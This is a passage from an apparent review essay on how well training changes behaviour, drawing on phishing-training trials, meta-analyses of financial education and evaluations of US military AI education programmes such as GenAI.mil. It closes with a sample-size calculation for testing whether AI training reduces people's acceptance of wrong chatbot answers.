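The researchers also tried reminders at six months. A video, a set of interactive examples and a full text each brought discrimination back to between 1.6 and 1.8, while a short text did not raise it significantly above its pre-tutorial level. The interactive examples and the full text also made people more likely to call any email phishing, which the tutorial had not done. The benefit of the video and the interactive examples lasted at least another six months, though each group had fewer than 20 people by then.

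The German test measured how well staff could spot fake emails when security was their main task, half of the emails were fake, and each link's real address was already on the screen. The San Diego emails arrived during ordinary work, when people first had to think of checking them. Staff who get better at telling fake emails from real ones in a test therefore won't necessarily click on fewer phishing links at work.

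A meta-analysis from Leiden University found that cybersecurity training improved measured outcomes by an average of 0.75 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*. But 48 of the studies measured things that are supposed to lead to behaviour, such as knowledge, attitudes and intentions. Only 33 measured behaviour, and some of those did so by asking people what they did. The researchers concluded that "changes in behaviour can only be observed minimally", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive.

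Researchers still often test people with a quiz, which is easier than tracking what they click. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) randomly assigned 51 students to a new training system, a commercial one or no training, and gave them a 25-question quiz after half an hour of learning.

### Does the difficulty of the emails hide the benefit?

Click rates depend heavily on the email. At a San Diego medical centre, 1.8% of recipients clicked the link in an email about resetting an Outlook password, and 30.8% clicked the link in one about vacation policy. The centre could have cut its click rate by 29 points just by switching from the second email to the first. Sommestad and Karlzén found an average click rate of 21% across 48 papers on field experiments (*A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*), but we can infer little about any one workforce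 from an average over such different emails.

Comparisons of click rates over time are hard to trust because the emails may differ in difficulty. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) followed employees through a year of simulated phishing emails and used the first month, before any training, as the baseline. Nobody received the same email twice, so if clicks fell, the later emails may have been easier to spot. Randomised trials avoid this problem because trained and untrained people receive the same emails, so harder emails don't explain the trials' small effects.

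Training might still work on some emails and not others. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested this with 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. Staff were randomly assigned a lecture with a quiz, the same lecture with interactive exercises, or no training until after the study. Within three months, each received one simulated phishing email, which the company's security staff had rated with the Phish Scale. The US standards agency NIST, on its page *Phishing*, describes the scale as a measure of how hard an email is for people to detect. An email is harder to detect if it contains few clues and fits the recipient's normal work.

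People clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. Training made no significant difference overall, with click rates of 10.5% for trained staff and 9.8% for untrained staff. However, only 462 people were untrained, because the company needed nearly everyone to take the course on time. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of training runs from a drop of about 2 percentage points in the click rate to a rise of 3.5. A benefit as large as San Diego's is consistent with these data, so the paper's title overstates the finding.

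Training seemed to work better on hard emails than on easy ones, by 9 to 10 points. But this was partly because trained people clicked more often than untrained people on easy emails, and only about 170 untrained people could have received a hard one. In San Diego, lessons worked better on the easier email. They reduced clicks from 3.4% to 1.1% on an email about a compromised account, which hardly anyone fell for, and had almost no effect on the vacation email. There is no consistent evidence that the averages hide a large benefit on the most dangerous emails.

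### Reporting suspicious emails

Employers may care more about whether staff report an attack than whether everyone avoids clicking on it, because one early report lets the IT department block the email for everyone. In the 15-month trial, about 10% of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The researchers estimate that if an attack reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 would report it.

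This shows that reporting is useful, not that training increases it. In the study by Rozema and Davis, 9.7% of trained staff and 8.9% of untrained staff reported the email, a difference that could easily be chance. *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), an early poster on the study, gave a 37% increase in reporting from interactive training, and its abstract lists a sample of about 4,000. In the full sample, the increase was about 11% and not statistically significant. Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the lesson raises later reporting by 0.8 points, but again there was no comparison group that clicked and saw no lesson. The San Diego trial did not study reporting. Training may therefore improve reporting a little, but the evidence doesn't justify citing that improvement to excuse a lack of effect on clicks.

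Reports can also be wrong. In the 15-month trial, 68% were accurate, or 79% if reports of spam are counted as accurate. A programme that rewarded every report would encourage people to send genuine emails to the IT department.

Reporting an AI error would protect fewer people than reporting a phishing email. Hundreds of employees may receive the same phishing email, so one person's report can protect the rest, but a chatbot may give each of them a different wrong answer.

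### When a small reduction is worth having

If everyone at UC San Diego Health received the same email, a 1.7-point reduction would mean about 340 fewer clicks. On average, almost 2,400 people would still click, and an attacker may need only one password. If the email went to ten people who decided independently, the chance that at least one would click would fall only from about 77% to 72%.

Each error in AI advice usually causes harm separately. If a lesson led doctors to accept an eighth fewer wrong recommendations, and the errors were equally serious, it would prevent about an eighth of the harm. An effect too small to protect a network much from an attacker could therefore be worthwhile for AI advice, if the lesson was cheap and did not make people reject many good recommendations. Most phishing trials can't show whether training makes people reject good messages, because they don't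 record what happens to genuine emails.

Even so, Ho and colleagues suggest that technical defences, such as password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website, may be a better investment than training. Lain and colleagues tested another alternative in their 15-month trial by showing a random two-thirds of the employees a warning above each simulated phishing email. People who saw a short warning clicked 1,427 times, 64% less than the 3,964 clicks in a group of about the same size that saw no warning. A longer warning that listed reasons for suspicion did not work significantly better.

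The test favored those warnings because the company put them on every simulated attack but not on suspicious real emails, so staff could have learned that a warning meant a test. A real filter would also miss some attacks and flag some genuine messages. But a warning on a particular email, like the traffic lights shown to doctors in Pakistan, appears when people have to decide, while their last lesson may have been months earlier.

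## Financial education and what people then do with money

Schools, employers and governments teach people about saving, borrowing and investing in the hope that they will handle money better. Researchers have tested whether this works far more often than they have tested the equivalent for AI, but they still disagree. The dispute centres on two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. One found that financial education hardly changes behaviour, and the other found a modest benefit. The two findings are closer than they seem, and together they suggest that the benefit is probably real but small.

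### Two meta-analyses

Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer (2013), in *Financial Literacy, Financial Education and Downstream Financial Behaviors*, pooled 201 studies. In 90 of them, people received some form of financial education, from a newsletter to a high school course, and researchers then looked at how they handled saving, debt, retirement and similar matters. The education explained about 0.1% of the variance in their behaviour. In the 15 studies that assigned the education at random, the effect was even smaller and not statistically significant.

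The other 111 studies involved no instruction and compared people's scores on a test of financial knowledge with their behaviour. The scores explained 1.8% of the variance in behaviour, about 16 times as much as instruction did. Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer suspected that this correlation reflected other traits. In two surveys of about 500 Americans each, knowledge predicted all five of the behaviours they asked about. Once they adjusted for numeracy, planning, confidence in finding financial information and willingness to take investment risks, it predicted only one behaviour in the first survey and two in the second. Correlations between AI literacy and reliance on AI could also reflect other traits.

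Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues (2022), in *Financial education affects financial knowledge and downstream behaviors*, pooled 76 randomized experiments with more than 160,000 participants. On average, education raised financial knowledge by about 0.2 standard deviations and improved financial behaviour by about 0.1. They found no significant fading of these effects over time, whereas Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer had found that the effects faded quickly.

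### Variance explained and standard deviations

Part of the disagreement is about units. Suppose 1,000 people take a course, 1,000 similar people do not, and those who took it later save 0.1 standard deviations more on average. If savings are measured in standard deviations, the variance within each group is 1. The average of all 2,000 people is halfway between the two group averages, so each group's average differs from it by 0.05.

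Variance due to the course = 0.05² = 0.0025

Total variance = 1 + 0.0025 = 1.0025

Share explained by the course = 0.0025 ÷ 1.0025 ≈ 0.25%

For two groups of equal size, r² = d² ÷ (d² + 4), where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations and r² is the share of variance explained. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations therefore explains 0.25% of the variance, which sounds much smaller. The 0.1% in the first meta-analysis corresponds to an effect of about 0.064 standard deviations.

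An effect of 0.1 standard deviations, which explains about 0.25% of the variance, can still matter in practice. If half of the people who skip a course have an emergency fund, an effect of this size means that 55% of those who take it have one. A cheap course could be worth giving for five more people in every hundred.

### Why the randomized trials still disagree

Converting the units does not settle the dispute, because the two estimates for randomized trials remain far apart. The table gives the main estimates in both units, assuming groups of equal size.

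| Studies pooled | Effect on behaviour (standard deviations) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| **Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer** | | |
| All 90 studies of teaching | 0.064 | 0.10% |
| The 15 randomized studies | 0.018 | 0.01% |
| **Kaiser and colleagues** | | |
| The 64 trials that measured behaviour | 0.100 | 0.25% |
| Same trials, weighted heavily towards the most precise | 0.053 | 0.07% |
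| Same trials, corrected for publication bias | 0.043 | 0.05% |
| The 7 trials large enough to detect an effect of 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.04% |

Many of the trials in the second meta-analysis appeared after the first was finished. Kaiser and colleagues rechecked the 15 earlier estimates and broadly agreed with only six. One of the estimates they disputed came from an Indian trial of lessons about rainfall insurance, which the first meta-analysis had recorded as reducing savings. The trial had measured insurance purchases, which the lessons slightly increased. Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer accepted the correction. Three other papers that the first meta-analysis had listed as weaker designs had used random assignment.

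Some of the disagreements are matters of judgement. In a study by Duflo and Saez, some employees were invited to an information fair about a retirement plan. Uninvited colleagues in the same departments responded as strongly as the invited employees, presumably because people talked to each other. The first meta-analysis counted only the effect of attending the fair, which was negative. Kaiser and colleagues also counted the effect on whole departments and got a positive figure.

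The rest of the gap comes largely from how much weight the large trials get. The main estimate of 0.1 allows the true effect to differ between programmes, which gives considerable weight to small trials, and these tend to report bigger effects. When Kaiser and colleagues gave the most precise trials much more weight, as the first meta-analysis did, the effect fell by about half. They regard that figure as a lower bound because the programmes differ so much, and it is still clearly above zero.

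Publication bias may also help explain the larger effects in newer research. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog suggests that journals may have readily published the first trials that found no effect, then accepted only large effects. Kaiser and colleagues found signs of such selection among effects above 0.5 standard deviations. Their corrected estimate of 0.043 is more than twice the 0.018 in the first meta-analysis but less than half their main estimate. A true average between 0.04 and 0.1 would fit most of this evidence.

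The effect also varied by behaviour. It was about 0.15 standard deviations on budgeting, 0.10 on saving and 0.04 on borrowing, though the borrowing effect could be due to chance. *Is financial knowledge enough?*, by Lorenz, Mauser and Zieser (2025) of the Austrian central bank, reviews 68 studies from richer countries. It concludes that education often improves knowledge but has mixed effects on attitudes and behaviour.

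### Teaching close to the moment of decision

Someone who learns about mortgages at 16 may not apply for one until 35. Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer therefore recommend "just-in-time" education, which teaches people about a decision shortly before they make it. Learners then have less time to forget the lesson and an obvious reason to pay attention.

The evidence comes from comparing studies that measured behaviour at different times after the teaching. One hour of teaching had about the same estimated effect when measured immediately as 12 hours did when measured ten months later. After about a year and a half, even 24 hours of teaching had no significant effect. The gains from the German phishing tutorial faded even faster.

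However, only 29 papers reported the delay, and the programmes differed in other ways. A short workshop for people about to join a pension plan may work better than a school course because its participants already want a pension. Kaiser and Menkhoff, in *Does Financial Education Impact Financial Literacy and Financial Behavior*, pooled 126 studies and also concluded that success depends on offering education at a "teachable moment", but they too compared different programmes.

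Kaiser and colleagues repeated the analysis of delay with 52 randomized trials and found no significant fading, but their estimate is too imprecise to show that the effects last. They estimated that each month of delay initially reduced the effect by 0.0018 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.012 to a rise of 0.008. At the fastest decline in that range, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would disappear in less than nine months if it kept falling at the same rate.

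A direct test of just-in-time teaching would give everyone the same lesson, but randomly assign some people to get it a week before the decision and others a year before. Until someone runs such tests, the case for it will depend mostly on what we know about forgetting.

### School courses and their effects years later

Some school programmes seem to have effects that last much longer than a year and a half. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Collins and Urban (2025) studied American states that began requiring personal finance education between 2008 and 2019. Five states required a separate course, and ten let schools teach the material within another subject. The researchers compared people aged 22 to 34 who had finished school before and after each change, using 14 states without a requirement as controls.

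Where the law required a separate course, the share of people with credit scores below 600, which make loans harder to get and more expensive, fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with a whole-sample average of 31%. Credit scores rose by 2 points, compared with an average of 660, though this was statistically significant only at the 10% level. Embedding the material in another course had no measurable effect on either outcome.

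These figures don't prove that separate courses work better. The difference between the two effects on credit scores could easily be chance, and states that chose the more demanding law may have differed in other ways. The contrast is clearer in a survey index of people's savings, spending and debts, which rose by 1.6 points on a 100-point scale where states required a separate course and hardly changed where they let schools teach the material within another course.

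Embedded lessons may have failed because many schools never taught them. *More States Require Personal Finance. But Does It Actually Work?* (Heubeck, 2026) reports Urban's finding that only 39% of students in states with embedded requirements get any personal finance instruction. Of the 39 states that now require the subject, 13 allow schools to embed it in another course.

Two large school experiments also found effects years later. In Brazil, Bruhn, de Souza Leão and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of High School Financial Education*, evaluated a programme in a trial with 892 schools. It raised students' financial proficiency by a quarter of a standard deviation, and they saved and budgeted more, but they also made more use of expensive credit to buy things. Bruhn, Garber and colleagues (2024), in *The Long-Term Impact of High School Financial Education*, then followed 16,000 students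 for nine years. Despite the early rise in expensive credit, students offered the programme were less likely than the others in the long run to borrow from expensive sources or repay late.

*Lasting Lessons* (Chong Chong, Frisancho and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 60,000 people in Peru seven years after a financial education experiment in schools. Those whose schools had taught the material had 7.2% more debt. They had moved away from revolving credit, such as credit card debt, and got slightly better terms. They repaid their loans about as well as the others, so the extra borrowing may have been sensible, and the increase in debt alone doesn't show that the teaching failed.

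Effects of this kind can outlast people's memory of the lesson. A student who avoids a bad loan at 19 may still have a better credit score at 30, even if she has forgotten how to calculate interest.

### Willis's objection about confidence

Lauren Willis, an American legal scholar, doubts that financial education can work. In *Against Financial Literacy Education*, she argues that financial products are too complex and change too fast for ordinary people to keep up, and that financial firms have far more resources than educators to reach them. She also objects to the hours of study, which most people could put to better use. Her most troubling claim is that education seems to make some people more confident without making them more able, which leads to worse decisions. For instance, someone might take an evening class on investing and then move her savings from a cheap fund into a few shares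 she picked herself.

Confidence can grow faster than skill. In experiments reported in *Overconfidence among beginners*, people learned to diagnose invented diseases from symptoms. They did not start out overconfident but became so after a few cases. The same research found that self-rated financial literacy surges among young adults and then levels off, while actual knowledge keeps rising with age. But this compares people of different ages, not people with and without a course, so it doesn't show that courses cause the surge. Similarly, people who rated their AI literacy higher overestimated their test scores more, but that doesn't show whether courses made them overconfident.

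The randomized trials are the best evidence against Willis's argument. If false confidence usually outweighed what people learned, those who took courses would have handled their money worse on average than those who didn't, but they handled it slightly better. This does not fully answer Willis, because she was writing about some consumers, and an average benefit can hide harm to a minority. The comparison also leaves out the value of the time participants spent on the courses.

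Education may make some people less confident. Collins and Urban describe earlier research in which personal finance requirements in school lowered the reported financial well-being of people whose education ended with a high school diploma. They suggest that the lessons gave these people more realistic expectations. If so, their lower questionnaire scores could be mistaken for harm when they reflected a useful correction. In the same research, quoted in *Do Required Personal Finance Classes Work?* (2025), men accounted for almost all of the average gain in reported well-being.

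Most trials define good behaviour as more saving or less debt, but neither is right for everyone. In *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2022) compared two financial lessons, one with practice and feedback and one without. The lessons seemed equally good when judged by test scores and by the direction in which people's choices moved, but only the one with practice and feedback reduced the average size of people's errors.

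For example, suppose an investment is worth $100, and two people value it at $70 and $110. Their average valuation is $90, and they are wrong by $20 on average. A rousing lesson on compound interest leads both to add $10. Their valuations are now $80 and $120, which average to the correct $100, but they are still wrong by $20 on average. A lesson that taught them to do the calculation might bring them to $95 and $105. The average would still be $100, but each person would be wrong by only $5.

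The first lesson changed people's general readiness to invest, much as a general warning about AI changes their readiness to accept its answers. *Financial Education, Financial Competence, and Consumer Welfare* (2017) argues that motivational rhetoric distracted people from the substance and led them to respond the same way whatever the circumstances. In an early version of the study, Ambuehl and colleagues found that a lesson on compound interest raised test scores and that people said they had applied what they learned, but their decisions did not improve. This supports Willis's doubts about many courses, while the later result suggests that practice and feedback can work better.

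### What carries over to AI courses

If AI lessons have effects as small as those of financial education, most experiments on AI lessons are far too small to detect them. Kaiser and colleagues calculate that a trial needs about 3,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. The Estonian experiment had 36 pupils, and He and colleagues' test of a tutorial had 249 participants. Neither found a clear benefit, but both could have missed one as large as that of a typical financial course.

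Colleagues tell each other about chatbots, as they did about the retirement fair, and this can distort workplace trials of AI training. If an employer trains half of each team, the two halves could show no difference because both have learned something, so it would be better to choose whole teams at random. Schools that plan to teach AI literacy within other subjects should also check that the lessons take place, since embedded personal finance lessons sometimes did not.

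The evidence on timing applies less well to AI literacy. Most people take out a mortgage only a few times in their lives, but many consult a chatbot every day. They can use a lesson about AI the same afternoon, which might slow forgetting, although daily use teaches them little if they never find out which answers were wrong. Teaching people at the moment of decision is also easier with AI. A finance teacher rarely knows when a former student is about to sign a loan, but a chatbot can display advice on how to check an answer next to the answer.

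Willis's point about the pace of change is probably more serious for AI than for money. Compound interest works as it always has, whereas a list of a chatbot's typical mistakes may be out of date within a year. But AI courses are easier to evaluate, because a researcher can check whether a court decision cited by a chatbot exists, while the right amount of debt for a person depends on her income, plans and attitude to risk.

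## What military AI education programmes have measured

Armed forces have more to lose than most employers when someone accepts a wrong AI output, and dozens of governments have agreed that training should help prevent this. Published accounts of six American military programmes suggest that evaluators mostly asked learners what they thought of the course and how much they felt they had learned. One programme tested knowledge. None of the accounts includes figures on whether learners later accepted fewer wrong outputs.

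### What the Political Declaration asks for

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is a list of ten measures that the United States drew up and presented in The Hague in February 2023. The Lieber Institute (2023), a research centre at West Point, notes that it is not legally binding. By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed it, according to an article on the website of the 315th Airlift Wing, a US Air Force unit. The declaration covers weapons and decision-support systems, including software for payroll and recruitment.

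Under one measure, states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". This understanding should let them make appropriate judgements in context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

The Declaration's training clause is based on the assumption that people who understand a system will use it better, and it doesn't define sufficient understanding. Another measure calls for rigorous testing of AI systems throughout their lives, but the Declaration includes no comparable test for the people who are to be trained. Endorsing states also promise to release appropriate information about how they carry out the measures, which a government could probably do by listing the courses it has run.

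The clause mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion, even though an air-defence operator can do as much harm by dismissing a correct warning as by believing a false alarm.

### The 2020 strategy and the Pentagon's chatbots

The US Department of Defense (2020) wrote its AI education strategy, which Congress had required, before the Declaration. The strategy called for targeted training across the department's whole workforce. DefenseScoop's *JAIC piloting artificial intelligence education for DOD* lists the strategy's six types of learner, who would lead, drive, create, embed, facilitate or employ AI. An official expected hundreds of thousands of the department's nearly 3 million people to get some training eventually. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon teams with MIT on artificial intelligence, big-data education* reports that the department gave all its staff access to MIT's online learning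 library in November 2023.

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff access to commercial chatbots. It started with Google's Gemini, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok followed at the end of August 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told everyone in the department to start using the platform immediately and to make AI a daily "teammate".

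The chatbots arrived before most of the training. At the launch, sources told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had issued no comprehensive guide or formal course, only rules such as a ban on uploading personal data. The department later promised comprehensive training in its press release on adopting ChatGPT. The release did not address the risk of factual errors, according to an article on the Joint Tactical Networking Center's website. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* reports that by the time the platform included those two chatbots, staff could take free live or on-demand training for each chatbot.

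In June 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that 1.5 million people were using GenAI.mil and that 50,000, or about one for every 30 users, had signed up for training, with more on a waiting list. Asked about the risks, Michael pointed to written policies and compared them to the rules for a web browser, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). Such rules can cover forbidden uses, such as uploading a colleague's medical file, but they don't help when someone believes a false sentence in a draft report, because believing it breaks no rule.

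The Pentagon has published more about how many people use GenAI.mil than about what they learn. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes an official who said in September that 1.7 million people had used the platform and that about 500,000 seemed to use it nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher figure from the same month. These figures describe behaviour at work, which few course evaluations do, but they don't measure reliance, because a daily user may check every draft carefully or check none.

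### Three kinds of learner at MIT

The best-documented evaluation is of a pilot that MIT ran for the US Air Force and Space Force. The pilot grouped the strategy's six types of learner into three and gave each group a programme lasting six to 12 months.

| Group | Job | Main teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Make strategic decisions | Existing MIT courses, an online course on working with AI, and three days of team exercises with robots |
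| Developers | Put AI systems into operation | Technical courses, including five days of hands-on work in person |
| Users | Work with AI tools | Self-paced online material for a general audience |

All three groups studied basic concepts, applications, responsible AI, coding and statistics, but in different depth, according to The Tech (2023), MIT's student newspaper.

The users seem to have had the least practice, although they were the most likely to face AI outputs in their daily work. That may have been unavoidable in a programme meant to grow to hundreds of thousands of people, since online reading costs much less than in-person sessions with robots. But the French workshop suggests that practice in questioning a chatbot is what changes behaviour, and the Estonian experiment gives little reason to expect much from reading alone.

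MIT News' *Program teaches US Air Force personnel the fundamentals of AI* describes an 18-month evaluation of the pilot. Researchers used interviews and several questionnaires to study how 230 learners fared with the material, and also questioned staff. MIT faculty looked for gaps in the curriculum. The team presented the results at an engineering education conference in Sweden in October 2022.

Learners liked hands-on work, teamwork, and online material that they could fit around their jobs. They wanted more contact with teachers and with each other, more teaching of professional skills, and more examples from their own work. All of this is evidence of reaction in Kirkpatrick's scheme. The faculty review doesn't belong to any of the four levels, because it assessed the courses rather than the learners.

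MIT News reports that the researchers found their approach effective and popular, but the results it describes are mainly evidence that it was popular. Andrés Felipe Salazar-Gomez, who led the study, says that leaders who had doubted the value of AI training embraced it by the end. Cynthia Breazeal, its principal investigator, says that the robot course gave leaders stronger intuitions about how AI works. Both may well be right, but they helped create the programme, and stronger intuitions are not necessarily more accurate. The team was still designing knowledge checks for the self-paced courses when the next round began.

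If the leaders then released more of their staff for training, that would be a change in behaviour on the job and useful to the Air Force, but it wouldn't show how anyone handled a wrong AI output.

### Courses meant to build trust

The three-day robot course, called Learning Machines, ran twice more in late 2022, with a simulated search and rescue by drones as its final project. Williams (2022) reports in *DAF-AI Accelerator hosts Learning Machines Course with MIT Media Lab* that the organisers planned to use course feedback to explore a version for the whole Air Force. They hoped such training would both help people assess AI applications critically and build trust between operators and AI, and the director of the Air Force's partnership with MIT said that "trusting AI starts with education".

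A course can aim to build both critical assessment and trust if people learn to tell good outputs from bad, but a feedback form can't show whether they learned this or just came to trust all outputs more.

The DAF-MIT AI Accelerator's *Education* page also lists enthusiasm for digital transformation, a desire to learn about AI and a history of strong performance among its requirements for course applicants. People who meet these requirements will probably rate an AI course more highly than personnel whose commanders sent them on it.

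### Sixty leaders who rated themselves

A later MIT workshop did collect answers before and after the teaching. *Scenario-based Emerging Technologies Workshop for Military Leaders* (Bagiati, Kennedy and colleagues) describes the four-day workshop, held in June 2023 for 60 leaders, including some officers from allied countries. It covered innovation, connected devices, big data and AI. Teams of six played rival chip manufacturers, and in one exercise they wrote rules for classifying images to see how a computer might do it. One goal was to change learners' view of new technology from "foe" to "(potential) friend".

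| Self-rating | Before (41 people) | After (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no familiarity with AI | 61% | 22% |
| Some familiarity to proficiency | 20% | 53% |
| Able to define AI | 68% | 98% |

Among those who answered afterwards, 90% found the material interesting, 94% saw some relevance to their work and 87% would recommend the workshop to a colleague.

The two columns compare partly different people, and Bagiati and colleagues could match only 28 learners across both questionnaires. At least 30 must have answered both, since 41 of the class of 60 answered before and 49 after, so the researchers presumably failed to match a few forms. The changes are large enough that most of the class probably did feel better informed, but comparing the 28 matched learners' answers before and after would have shown this more clearly.

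What participants learned is harder to judge, because self-ratings are a poor guide to test scores. The workshop aimed to teach vocabulary, so the researchers could have asked participants to define AI in writing instead of asking whether they could. Marking 60 short definitions would have taken an afternoon and provided evidence of learning.

The teams' final plans were closer to a test of skill. Instructors and Air Force representatives judged them and awarded a prize, but the paper gives no scores, and a good team plan doesn't show what each member could do.

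### Army technicians and test pilots

The US Army and Carnegie Mellon University ran a course for technicians who build and maintain AI systems. *AI Technicians* (Savelka, Kultur and colleagues, 2025) reports that over four years, 59 Army employees completed it. The course grew from 16 to 32 weeks of full-time study and included projects in programming, data and machine learning.

Trainees took a test of knowledge and skills at the start and end of each term, and scores rose in each of the three years reported, which is evidence of learning. There was no comparison group, but people are unlikely to pick up this much cloud computing and Python in a few months without being taught, so the course probably caused most of the gain. The Army also became better at choosing trainees over the years, so it is less clear that the course itself improved, as Savelka and colleagues suggest it did.

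Confidence also rose, but by less in the latest year, when test scores were highest. The researchers think a demanding course and a large final project at the same time may have limited the gain. An evaluator who saw only the confidence ratings might have concluded that the teaching had got worse.

The researchers also talked to supervisors once graduates had settled into their jobs, to find out how well the training fitted the work. None of the six programmes came closer to measuring behaviour on the job. The paper does not report what the supervisors said, and it leaves studies of graduates' job performance to future research. Those studies would also have to look at how graduates decide whether to believe a system's output, since a technician may keep a system running faultlessly without ever making that decision.

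Test pilots do have to make that decision, because their job is to find out where a system fails. In August 2025, 40 students, pilots and technicians spent two weeks at MIT, where they programmed small autonomous cars and applied machine learning to problems such as spotting anomalies in flight tests. *Air Force Test Pilot School Collaborates with DAF-MIT AI Accelerator* (Epperly and Rodriguez, 2025) describes the content and quotes two of the organisers, but reports no measure of what participants learned. The school plans to send each new class on such a course, alternating between MIT and Stanford, so it could test every class before and after by giving them a system with known faults and counting how many they find.

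### The programmes compared

| Programme | Learners | What the published accounts report | Kirkpatrick level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force and MIT pilot | 230 leaders, developers and users | Questionnaires and interviews about the courses | Reaction |
| Learning Machines, late 2022 | Air Force staff in two sessions | Plans to use course feedback | Reaction |
| MIT workshop, 2023 | 60 leaders | Satisfaction and self-rated familiarity with AI | Reaction |
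| AI Technicians | 59 Army employees | Knowledge tests and confidence ratings | Learning and reaction |
| Test Pilot School, 2025 | 40 students, pilots and technicians | Attendance | None |
| GenAI.mil training | 50,000 sign-ups by June 2026 | Sign-ups, and users of the platform | None for the training |

The table lists self-rated familiarity under reaction because such ratings record how people felt about their knowledge. A more generous evaluator might count them as weak evidence of learning.

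All six programmes are American, and four come from the same partnership between the Air Force and MIT, so they can't show how often armed forces in general measure behaviour. The Pentagon may also have results that it hasn't published.

### Why behaviour is hard to measure

Secrecy is an obstacle to this research. GenAI.mil started on an unclassified network, but Harper reports plans to put advanced models on secret and top-secret networks as well, where outside researchers can't easily study decisions. A military would also have good reason to hide the results, since enemies would like to know how often its analysts accept false information.

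Armed forces also move people to new posts every few years, so a researcher who returns six months after a course may find that some of the learners have left, along with the supervisors who knew how they worked before the course.

For some decisions, nobody can say which advice was right. Michael described how AI could recommend the best time to strike a target that people have already selected, given the weather and the position of friendly forces. The outcome would not show whether the recommendation was right, because a different hour might have been better even if the strike succeeded, and a strike may fail through bad luck even if the advice was sound.

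Getting permission also takes time. The study of the 2023 workshop used only a questionnaire, but ethics reviewers at MIT and in the Air Force had to approve it, commanders had to agree that their people could be invited, and each participant had to consent. An experiment that deliberately gives officers false information would presumably face closer scrutiny.

These obstacles matter much less for ordinary office work. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* describes a workshop on GenAI.mil where instructors showed how to build a simple assistant that answers questions from a single official document, such as the rules on dress and appearance. Those rules aren't secret, and anyone can check an answer against them. Some military tasks also have known answers, such as the aircraft identification task that researchers have given to West Point cadets.

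### What the simpler measures are good for

Feedback forms help teachers improve a course by revealing problems that a count of accepted errors would not. Participants in the 2023 workshop complained that chip manufacturing was unfamiliar and that some exercises did not reinforce the lectures. After the pilot, the MIT team set out to add examples from defence work.

Reaction also affects whether people finish a course, and most of the San Diego phishing lessons went unfinished.

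Knowledge tests can show why a course failed. If graduates still accept wrong outputs, their teachers need to know whether the graduates never understood the system's limits or understood them but didn't check the outputs. A short test might have caught Rudwin Ayala's misunderstanding of what his firm's AI tool could do before he used it in the Walmart case.

Measuring reliance matters most for people who read AI outputs every day, including hundreds of thousands on GenAI.mil. A general who decides which systems to buy may rarely see their outputs, so it would make more sense to test whether she asks suppliers the right questions.

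### What a test with planted errors would need

The Pentagon could use the waiting list for GenAI.mil training to run such a test. It could choose by lottery who takes the course first, then test both groups before the second group starts.

In the test, people would see the chatbot's answers to questions about unclassified regulations and decide whether to use each answer. Most answers would be right and some wrong. Real chatbot errors would be better than invented ones, which may be unusually easy or hard to spot. The test should take place several weeks after the course, with the regulations available to anyone who wanted to check.

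Suppose untrained people accept 40% of the wrong answers, and the Pentagon wants to know whether training lowers this to 30%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such a fall at the usual 5% level of significance. If every decision were independent, the number needed in each group would be:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.70) ÷ (0.40 − 0.30)² ≈ 353

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no decisions vary by chance.

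One person can make several decisions, but those decisions aren't independent, because a more trusting person will tend to accept more wrong answers. If any two decisions by the same person correlate at 0.2, having each person make ten multiplies the number of decisions needed by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8. The test would then need about 990 decisions per group, which 99 people could make.

| Wrong answers judged by each person | People needed in each group |
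|---|---|
| 1 | 353 |
| 5 | 127 |
| 10 | 99 |
| 20 | 85 |

If each person judges ten wrong answers instead of one, the test needs far fewer people. Going from ten to 20 reduces each group by only 14 people and doubles everyone's work. A sensible size would therefore be about 200 people in total, or 0.4% of those who had signed up for training by June 2026. If the 60 leaders at the MIT workshop had formed two equal groups and judged ten wrong answers each, the smallest fall the test could reliably have detected would have been from 40% to about 23%.

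The effect of training may be smaller than ten points. Detecting a fall from 40% to 35% would take about 410 people in each group. Lessons on phishing and finance have mostly had small effects, so a careful planner would probably plan for the larger sample.

The test also has to measure whether training makes people reject more right answers. If one answer in five is wrong, a person who judges ten wrong answers also judges 40 right ones. Cutting the acceptance rate for wrong answers by ten percentage points would prevent one mistake per person. With 100 people in each group and about 90% of right answers accepted, the margin of error on the acceptance rate for right answers would be roughly four points. Even if the test found no fall in that rate, training might still be causing each person to reject up to 1.6 more right answers. Ruling out a loss as large as the gain would take about 250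 people per group, assuming the two kinds of mistake are equally serious.

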